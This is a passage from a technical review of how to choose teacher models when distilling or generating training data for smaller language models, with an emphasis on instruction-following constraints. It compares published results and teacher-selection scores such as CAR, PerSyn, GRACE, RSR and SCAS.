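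The pretraining result may have more to do with the students' origin than with difficulty. Mistral made the students by cutting layers and dimensions out of Mistral Small 3.1, the weaker teacher. Yet this shared origin didn't make it the better teacher in post-training. *Ministral 3* gives no scores for the post-training comparison and no results on a constraint benchmark, so the comparison only suggests what worked for one developer.

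In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) found a similar pattern in a better-controlled pretraining experiment. They trained a 1.7B student with 24 teachers that differed in size and amount of training. Among the teachers trained longest, the 1.7B one improved the student's average benchmark result by 4.3%, the 3.8B one by 3.5% and the 8B one by 2.8%. An 8B teacher with a tenth as much training also improved it by 4.3%, so size alone doesn't explain the smaller gains. However, the student was learning to predict web text, which is very different from learning to obey a word limit.

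The most direct evidence on constraints comes from Liu, Ma and colleagues' *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on Tülu 3, a public set of 939,000 instructions and responses, and used the resulting model to teach three smaller Llama students. Each student was trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, with half of the training signal coming from responses in the dataset and half from responses the student wrote itself. The table compares loose IFEval scores after ordinary SFT and after distillation.

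| Student | SFT, 10K examples | Distilled, 10K | SFT, 100K | Distilled, 100K | SFT, 939K | Distilled, 939K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 12.4 | 15.7 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 36.6 | 39.9 |
| 3B | 27.7 | 29.2 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 57.3 | 58.6 |
| 8B | 49.0 | 51.8 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 69.0 |

The 1B student did better with distillation at all nine dataset sizes that Liu, Ma and colleagues tried, by 1.9 points on average, even though its teacher was 70 times its size. If a large gap did harm, the harm should have been greatest for this student. The 3B student also did better at all nine sizes, by 1.6 points on average, and the 8B student did better at seven. Most of the individual gains are small enough to be chance, but gains in 25 of the 27 comparisons are hard to dismiss. However, the distilled students had already been through SFT on the same examples, so some of the gain may come from the extra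 training.

With the full dataset, SFT and distillation gave the 8B student nearly the same average over five benchmarks. Liu, Ma and colleagues reasoned that a teacher trained on the student's own data could add little. They replaced it with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is the same size but has had much more post-training, and the average rose by about 4%. The student's loss also kept improving, whereas with the first teacher it had fluctuated around its starting level. The teacher with the larger lead over the student helped more. IFEval and InfoBench were only two of the five benchmarks, so the average does not show how much of the gain was in following constraints.

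The training method could matter too. Liu, Ma and colleagues also trained the 8B Llama student to copy complete responses from the original 70B teacher, five for each instruction. It scored 63.6 on IFEval, compared with 69.0 when it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities, a difference of 29 prompts. They conclude that the method makes little difference, because the averages across five benchmarks were only a point apart. The method does seem to have affected how well this student followed constraints, but a 7B Qwen student scored about 65 on IFEval with either method.

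### Letting the student write and the teacher score

On-policy distillation, the method that Zhao and colleagues used, goes further and drops the fixed responses altogether. The teacher only supplies its own probabilities at each point in the student's text. If q(x) is the student's probability for token x and p(x) is the teacher's, the usual loss at that position is

KL = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ).

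Suppose the user asks for a letter with no introduction. The student is equally likely to begin with "Here" or "Dear", while the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51, and it is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. In SFT, the student would instead copy the teacher's whole letter, including phrases it would never have written itself.

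This method should reduce the style problem because the student trains on its own text, but it can't remove the problem, because the teacher still scores every word by its own habits. In maths, *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) found that the teacher's feedback was 3.5 times as strong on words of style as on mathematical ones, so much of it pushes the student to sound like the teacher. To decide which habits to strengthen, the paper compares the student with its own untuned base model, because the difference between them shows how this particular student has learned to reason.

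*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much a teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, could help a student, Qwen3-1.7B, before any training. The student solved maths problems while the researchers replaced single tokens at points where the teacher preferred a different one. The student alone solved 28.4% of the problems. With about 24 replacements per solution, at points of strong disagreement, it solved 54.3%. With about 408, it solved 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%. The student wrote all the other tokens, so it could evidently follow the teacher's line of reasoning once corrected. This weakens the idea that such solutions are beyond a small model, although following a correction is easier than learning to make it.

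Training passed on only part of this advantage. In maths, on-policy distillation raised the student's score from 27.1% to 48.8%, and the student came to agree with the teacher at about a third of the points where they had differed. The student adopted the teacher's preferred token 14.6% of the time when that token was outside the student's top 16, and 37.0% of the time otherwise. Li, Hou and colleagues used a version of the loss that covers only the student's top 16 tokens, which probably explains much of that difference.

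On IFEval, the same pair of models showed no overall gain. The student scored 67.4% on strict prompt-level accuracy after 16 training steps, 69.0% after 64 and about 66% at the end, far below the teacher's 83.9%. The teacher's corrections were still useful, since replacing about 18 tokens per response raised the trained student's score from 66.3% to 72.0%, and replacing about 84 raised it to 74.0%.

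Li, Hou and colleagues suspect that training taught the student some good choices but weakened others. Where the student had agreed with the teacher all along, the probability it gave to their shared choice fell from 97.4% to 93.2%. If it sampled without any adjustment, it would pick something else about seven times in 100 such tokens instead of three. Most of those changes would be harmless in a chat, but a single comma breaks a ban on commas. The teacher was little more than twice the student's size and came from the same family, so neither a huge capability gap nor a foreign style is an obvious explanation. The result also comes from a single run with one pair of models, and on-policy distillation did not help Llama and Gemma students much in maths either.

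Choosing when to trust the teacher may help. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) uses the teacher's guidance only on prompts where the teacher's own answers pass a reliability check. It reports a 1.65-point improvement in instruction following for a 4B student whose teacher specialised in that skill. Across two student sizes and seven benchmarks, the students beat their specialist teachers in 7 of 14 comparisons. The filter selects prompts that the teacher can answer reliably, which matters more here than the teacher's overall strength.

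The teacher can also be an earlier checkpoint of the student. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, used one to restore IFEval scores that further training had lowered. Such a teacher is the same size as the student, behaves in nearly the same way, and is better only at the skill the student has lost. It is much like the sibling models that worked so well as teachers for Zhao and colleagues.

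## Can the best teacher be predicted before training?

Testing teachers by training students on their data takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues needed 1.9 million responses and 95 training runs to compare 19 response generators on five small students. A developer choosing among a few teachers would rather rank them from a small sample before training anything, and several groups have proposed scores for this since 2024. The better scores rank teachers much more accurately than model size does, but most of the evidence comes from chat and maths, and none of the main tests used prompts built around constraints.

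### Dividing quality by unfamiliarity

Xu and colleagues designed the Compatibility-Adjusted Reward (CAR) to explain why larger generators sometimes made worse teachers. For one teacher's responses and one student,

CAR = r / (1 + βL).

Here r is the average score a reward model gives the responses, and L is the untrained student's average loss on them. A low loss means high compatibility, because the student already assigns the responses high probability. The constant β controls how much a high loss counts against a teacher, and Xu and colleagues set it to 3.

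A hypothetical teacher with a reward of 20 and a loss of 0.8 has a CAR of 20 / 3.4 = 5.88. A second with a reward of 18 and a loss of 0.6 has a CAR of 18 / 2.8 = 6.43. The second teacher ranks higher by CAR despite its lower reward.

The formula works only if rewards are positive. If two teachers both have a reward of −2, the one with a loss of 0.8 scores −0.59 and the one with a loss of 0.6 scores −0.71, so the less compatible teacher scores higher. Even when all rewards are positive, the choice of zero point can change the ranking. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses, so only the differences between rewards have a fixed meaning. Subtracting 10 from both rewards in the first example changes the teachers' scores to 2.94 and 2.86, which puts the first teacher ahead instead of the second.

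Xu and colleagues tested CAR by comparing its ranking of the 19 teachers with the ranking by the students' actual win rates. The table shows the average rank correlation over five students. The figure for CAR with the 8B reward model is calculated from the paper's results for each student.

| Predictor | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CAR with a 27B reward model | 0.889 |
| The 27B reward model alone | 0.871 |
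| IFD, computed with the student | 0.837 |
| An 8B reward model alone | 0.804 |
| CAR with the same 8B reward model | 0.798 |
| Response length | 0.590 |
| ArmoRM, another 8B reward model | 0.566 |
| The student's perplexity | 0.432 |

Adding compatibility to the quality score barely improves the prediction here. It raises the correlation by 0.018 with the larger reward model, mostly because of one student, Qwen2.5-3B, and lowers it slightly with the smaller one. Xu and colleagues write that CAR beats the reward model alone even with the weaker reward model, but for Qwen2-1.5B, adding compatibility lowered the correlation from 0.790 to 0.747. The choice of reward model matters far more, with correlations ranging from 0.566 to 0.871 across the three they tried.

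Perplexity, which rises with the student's loss, is a poor predictor by itself. Xu and colleagues treat it as a measure of difficulty, and data selection usually favours difficult examples, so the positive correlation may mean that students learned more from less familiar responses. IFD, the difficulty measure that Hui and colleagues adapted, predicted almost as well as the best reward model and doesn't require one.

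All these correlations are with win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. A reward model and a judge model both estimate which answer people would prefer, so it isn't surprising that one predicts the other. Feuer and Hegde found that teachers rank quite differently on AlpacaEval and IFEval, so a high CAR is weak evidence that a teacher will improve constraint adherence.

### A different teacher for each prompt

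Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, did test their method on IFEval. They released the method, PerSyn, in October 2025 and published it at the ACL conference in July 2026. Instead of choosing one teacher for the whole dataset, PerSyn chooses one for each prompt. It scores a response y as

reward(y) = 0.6 × quality(y) + 0.4 × learnability(y).

Quality is a reward model's score for the response, and learnability is the student's average log-probability per token of that response. PerSyn normalises both across teachers before adding them, which avoids CAR's problem with the zero point.

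Zhang and colleagues train a router to predict the best teacher from the prompt alone, which avoids scoring every teacher's response to every prompt. All 19 teachers answer 2,500 sample prompts, and their responses are ranked by reward. The router, a 1.5B model with one output for each teacher, is trained on pairs of teachers to predict which one ranked higher on each prompt. For the remaining prompts, only the teacher that the router picks writes a response. With 50,000 prompts, this takes about 95,000 responses instead of 950,000. Each student needs its own router, because learnability depends on the student.

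The table gives instruction-level strict scores on IFEval. The strongest teacher was Llama-3.1-405B throughout. The "random" column comes from a dataset in which a randomly chosen teacher answered each prompt.

| Student | Strongest teacher | Random | Strongest of the same family | CAR's choice | PerSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.61 | 41.35 | 42.44 | 43.03 | 44.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.89 | 29.78 | 28.25 | 30.53 | 32.31 |
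| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.85 | 53.66 | 55.43 | 55.75 | 57.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.71 | 49.82 | 48.36 | 50.23 | 51.34 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45.68 | 46.71 | 48.15 | 48.52 | 49.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.84 | 57.26 | 59.07 | 60.32 | 62.15 |

Zhang and colleagues report that PerSyn improves IFEval by 8.7%. This is the relative gain for Qwen2.5-3B over the strongest teacher, Llama-3.1-405B, and it amounts to 3.55 points. Choosing teachers at random also beat Llama-3.1-405B for all nine students they trained, including the three that the table omits, so either that model is a poor teacher or a mixture of teachers helps. PerSyn beats random choice by 2.8 points on average.

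PerSyn's lead over CAR's choice is smaller, between 1.1 and 1.8 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, that is about nine of the roughly 830 constraints in IFEval, which could easily be chance. But PerSyn leads for all nine students, each trained on its own dataset, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The larger students gained at least as much as the smaller ones, and the 14B student gained the most.

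CAR's top choices also show why a high correlation doesn't guarantee a good first choice. For Llama-3.2-3B, Zhang and colleagues list Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as CAR's top choice, but that teacher came eighth of 19 in the win rates that Xu and colleagues measured for the same student. Its average score was 6.2, compared with 10.8 for the best teacher. Zhang and colleagues may have computed CAR with a smaller reward model, which could have changed the choice. For Qwen2.5-3B, CAR's top choice was the student's own Instruct version, which had the highest win rate.

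Quality matters more than learnability in PerSyn too. Removing either lowered the average over six benchmarks for each of the five smaller students, but removing quality lowered it more. A roughly accurate router also seems to be enough. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its predictions with the actual best-scoring teacher for each prompt, the average over three chat benchmarks changed by less than 0.7 points for every student, and two of the five scored slightly lower.

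The router reportedly sent over 95% of prompts to smaller teachers. "Smaller" here must mean smaller than the 405B model, since Qwen2.5-72B received a large share of prompts for every student.

PerSyn used general prompts from Magpie and did not check whether responses met any constraints in them. A general reward model may prefer a helpful 60-word answer to a dull 50-word one, even if the prompt set a limit of 50 words. For constraint data, a developer could replace the quality score with a check of whether the response meets the constraints. Zhang and colleagues did much the same for maths, scoring a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0.

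A learnability score based on the student's loss could also favour responses that break a constraint. If a prompt bans the letter E, a response that obeys has to use words the student would rarely choose, so it will have a higher loss than an ordinary answer that breaks the rule. Comparing losses only among responses that pass the checker avoids this.

### What the student's gradients and rankings reveal

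The student's loss is a weak predictor in maths as well. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a rank correlation of 0.44 between the student's loss on a teacher's responses and its later score on GSM8K. The correlation for the teacher's own score was even weaker, at 0.11. The paper's alternative, GRACE, uses gradients, which describe how training on a response would change the student's parameters.

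GRACE prefers teachers whose responses require small and consistent changes. It divides a sample of a teacher's responses into ten parts. For each response in one part, it computes

hᵀ M⁻¹ h,

where h is the student's gradient for that response, compressed to 512 numbers, and M summarises the directions of the gradients in the other nine parts. The average over all responses is the GRACE score, and lower is better. Suppose there are just two directions, and 80% of the other gradients point along the first and 20% along the second. A gradient of length 1 then costs 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 in the common direction and 1 / 0.2 = 5 in the rare one. A response that pulls the student somewhere few other responses do therefore counts heavily against the teacher.

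Panigrahi and colleagues tested 15 teachers, each at eight sampling temperatures. On GSM8K, GRACE's rank correlation with student scores was 0.86 for a 1B Llama student and 0.74 for a 1B OLMo student. Selecting the teacher by GRACE left the Llama student within 0.3 points of the best available result, while selecting the teacher that scored highest itself left the student 7.7 points short. For a 3B student on the harder MATH test, the gaps were 3.9 points with GRACE and 5.9 with the highest-scoring teacher.

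GRACE needs access to the student's gradients and 512 prompts with four responses each, about a sixtieth of the training data. It doesn't need a reward model or a checker. It can also help choose a temperature: it selected 0.9 for a 3B Qwen teacher when the best was 0.8, and 0.5 for a 1.5B Qwen teacher when the best was 0.4. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that repetition could distort its results, because repeated text becomes easy to predict and produces small gradients. This is a particular risk with constraint data, since a model can meet a keyword constraint by repeating the word.

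Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, argue that a good response should be informative as well as familiar. If the student would have written it anyway, it has little to learn. If the response is too foreign, the student can't absorb it. Their score, the Rank-Surprisal Ratio (RSR), adds up two quantities over the tokens of a response and divides one by the other:

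RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal.

Surprisal is the negative log of the probability that the student gives to a token. Rank is the token's position when the student's next-token options are sorted from most to least probable. The ratio is rank divided by surprisal, and lower is better. If the student gives a token a probability of 2%, its surprisal is 3.9. The ratio is then 3 / 3.9 = 0.77 if the token is the student's third choice, and 7.7 if it is the thirtieth. The score therefore favours responses that are improbable but still among the student's leading options.

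Yang and colleagues trained five students on long maths solutions from 11 teachers, repeating each combination three times. The next table gives the average absolute value of each rank correlation.

| Predictor | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| RSR | 0.86 |
| GRACE | 0.59 |
| The student's average surprisal | 0.49 |
| The teacher's own maths score | 0.23 |
| The teacher's parameter count | 0.01 |

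Results for Qwen2.5-7B show why surprisal alone is a poor predictor of the best teacher. The student scored 47.6 with solutions from Magistral-Small, which had an average surprisal of 0.55, 52.0 with those from Qwen3-8B (0.65), and 42.7 with those from GPT-OSS-20B (1.36). Choosing the teacher with the most familiar solutions would have led to Magistral-Small instead of Qwen3-8B.

RSR takes little compute, since it needs only one pass of the student over each response. The correlation was just as high with 200 responses per teacher as with 5,000, but lowering the cap on rank from 100 to 50 reduced it to 0.70.

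Yang and colleagues also used RSR to choose among six teachers, based on 200 responses from each. The five students averaged 48.8 with the teacher RSR ranked first, compared with 49.4 for the best possible choices and 47.7 for always using the largest teacher. But RSR ranked the same teacher, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, first for every student. That model also had the highest maths score of the six, so choosing the best performer would have given the same result, and this test is weaker evidence for RSR than the correlations are.

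### Choosing among correct answers

GRACE was close to the best possible predictor in its own paper but much weaker in the tests by Yang and colleagues, where RSR did better. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, May 2026) found the reverse when it used each score to choose training answers. Its Qwen2.5-7B student averaged 56.8 over six benchmarks with GRACE and 46.9 with RSR. The papers used different students and kinds of solution, so both results may be right for their own setting. If so, a developer can't assume that the score that works best on maths will also work best on constraints.

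Hu and colleagues propose a third score as part of a method called Student-Centric Answer Sampling (SCAS), which chooses among correct answers to the same question. The score estimates how large a change each answer would cause in the student, without computing gradients. It combines two terms:

cost = (1 − λ) d_A² ‖μ_A‖² + λ d_A d_Q (μ_A · μ_Q).

Here d_A and d_Q are the student's average loss on the answer and on the question. The vectors μ_A and μ_Q are the averages of the student's internal representations of the answer tokens and the question tokens, and λ sets the balance between the terms. The cost is high when the student assigns the answer a low probability and the answer's tokens have similar representations, because their effects on the parameters then add up. SCAS picks at random from the lowest-cost fifth of the answers to each question, trains the student, and recalculates the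 costs for the next round. Always picking the lowest-cost answer worked less well.

Thirty teachers supplied the training answers for maths, but only one, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, supplied them for IFEval. It wrote ten responses to each Magpie prompt, so the IFEval results compare ways of choosing among one teacher's responses, not ways of choosing among teachers.

| Selection method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
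|---|---|---|---|
| SCAS | 24.40 | 61.37 | 68.58 |
| IFD | 24.03 | 60.48 | 61.92 |
| GRACE | 23.32 | 58.75 | 62.70 |
| Perplexity | 23.29 | 60.40 | 62.29 |
| RSR | 22.77 | 56.56 | 60.07 |

SCAS leads for all three students, but by only two prompts for the smallest and five for the 3B model. Its lead of almost six points for the 7B student is much harder to attribute to chance. All three students were already instruction-tuned, though, and further training on general chat data may have made them worse at following constraints. Guo and colleagues measured 72.6 for the 7B model on strict prompt-level IFEval before any further training, and Geng and colleagues list 64.0 for the 3B model. If the papers ran IFEval in similar ways, SCAS mainly limited the damage from the chat data.

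Hu and colleagues also report that their score has an average rank correlation of 0.78 with true gradient values for the 3B student and 0.84 for the 7B one. These figures measure how well the score approximates gradient values, as it was designed to do, and not how well it predicts a student's results, so they aren't comparable with those for CAR, GRACE or RSR.

### Scores that include a trained student

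Some scores can't predict the best teacher before training because calculating them requires training a student on each teacher's data. One example is the PG-Score from *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, April 2026), which compared ten teachers in six languages. Half of the score measures the teacher's data by the variety of its prompts and responses, the base model's perplexity on the responses, and a judge model's ratings. The other half measures how much a student improves on tests of cultural knowledge, chat and maths after training on the data.

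Gemma 3 27B had the highest average PG-Score, 0.73, while the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.14 and ranked ninth. The 4B Gemma model ranked fifth. Statistical summaries of the data alone explained 66% of the variation in student performance, so measuring the data can replace some but not all training runs.

Miranda and colleagues' results also suggest that a teacher ranking made with one student carries over only partly to another. They repeated the comparison with four base models in three languages, and the rank correlation between any two of the resulting rankings ranged from 0.57 to 0.87. Good teachers tended to remain good, but the best one could change. A teacher from the student's own family ranked in the top two for three of the four base models. The exception was Llama 3.1, whose teachers were generally weak in these languages. A teacher from the student's family is thus a reasonable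 first guess when a developer knows nothing else, but the tests didn't include constraints.

The table compares what the six scores require and where their evidence comes from.

| Score | Needed for each student | Reported accuracy or effect | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAR | Responses from each teacher, a reward model, the student's loss | Rank correlation 0.89 | Chat win rates |
| PerSyn | 2,500 prompts answered by all teachers, a reward model, a trained router | 1.1 to 1.8 points above CAR's choice on IFEval | IFEval, truthfulness, LiveBench, maths |
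| GRACE | About 2,000 responses per teacher, the student's gradients | Rank correlation 0.74 to 0.86 in its own paper, 0.59 in a later one | Maths |
| RSR | 200 responses per teacher, one pass of the student | Rank correlation 0.86 | Maths |
| SCAS | Several correct answers per question, one pass of the student in each round | Best or tied for best on all six tests for three Qwen students | Maths, IFEval, LiveBench |
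| PG-Score | A finished training run for each teacher | Data measures alone explain 66% of the variation | Culture, chat and maths in six languages |

### Selecting responses is safer than discarding prompts

The evidence on constraints is against also using these scores to filter a dataset, for example by keeping only the best tenth of its examples. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* found in April 2026 that selecting data by quality did not improve IFEval results over training on everything.

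Discarding examples probably hurts because it removes some kinds of constraint along with the bad responses. An unusual request, such as a poem without the letter E, is likely to score poorly under both the student and a reward model, so a quality filter may drop it early. If the training data has no other example of that constraint, higher average quality won't make up for the loss.

PerSyn and SCAS avoid this risk because they choose among responses to the same prompt and keep every prompt that has an acceptable response. The compliance filter in a constraint pipeline instead removes wrong responses, and when every response to a prompt fails, it discards the prompt too. Using a weak teacher can therefore unintentionally narrow the range of constraints.

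### A cheap pilot for constraint data

These results support testing teachers on a sample of the real prompts and judging them mainly by the checker, with the student's loss as a minor measure. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but the experiments above give some support for each step.

1. Draw about 300 prompts from the planned dataset, with every type of constraint and every number of constraints represented. Yang and colleagues needed only 200 responses per teacher to rank teachers in maths.

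2. Have each candidate write four responses to every prompt. Include the student's own instruction-tuned version and at least one model from another family, because no simple rule about size or family has held up everywhere. Five candidates would write 6,000 responses, compared with 250,000 if each answered 50,000 prompts once.

3. Run the checker and record two numbers for each teacher: the share of responses that pass, and the share of prompts with at least one passing response. Suppose teacher A passes 50% of the time but covers only 60% of prompts, while teacher B passes 35% of the time and covers 80%. Out of 10,000 prompts, A would supply examples for 6,000 and B for 8,000. B is likely to be the better choice unless its extra responses cost too much.

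4. If two teachers have similar coverage, compare their passing responses to the same prompts. Use a reward model first and the student's loss second, since quality mattered more in both CAR and PerSyn. RSR is a cheap addition, but its value for constraints is unknown.

5. Train the student on a few thousand passing examples from each of the best two teachers, using the same prompts and two random seeds. Then test it on new types of constraint and on general tasks. With 2,000 test prompts, sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points, and code can check that many responses almost for free.

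The last step takes the most resources, but the scores can't yet replace it. It is also limited, because the teacher that is better at a few thousand examples may not be better at 100,000.

The pilot may also show that no single teacher is enough. In PerSyn's maths experiments, the router sent a small share of problems to teachers that write long chains of reasoning. A strong 7B maths model could solve only 7.4% of those problems, and when it answered them instead, the student's average fell by 1.3%. For constraint data, a developer could likewise let a cheap teacher answer most prompts and use a stronger one only for prompts where every response from the cheap teacher fails.
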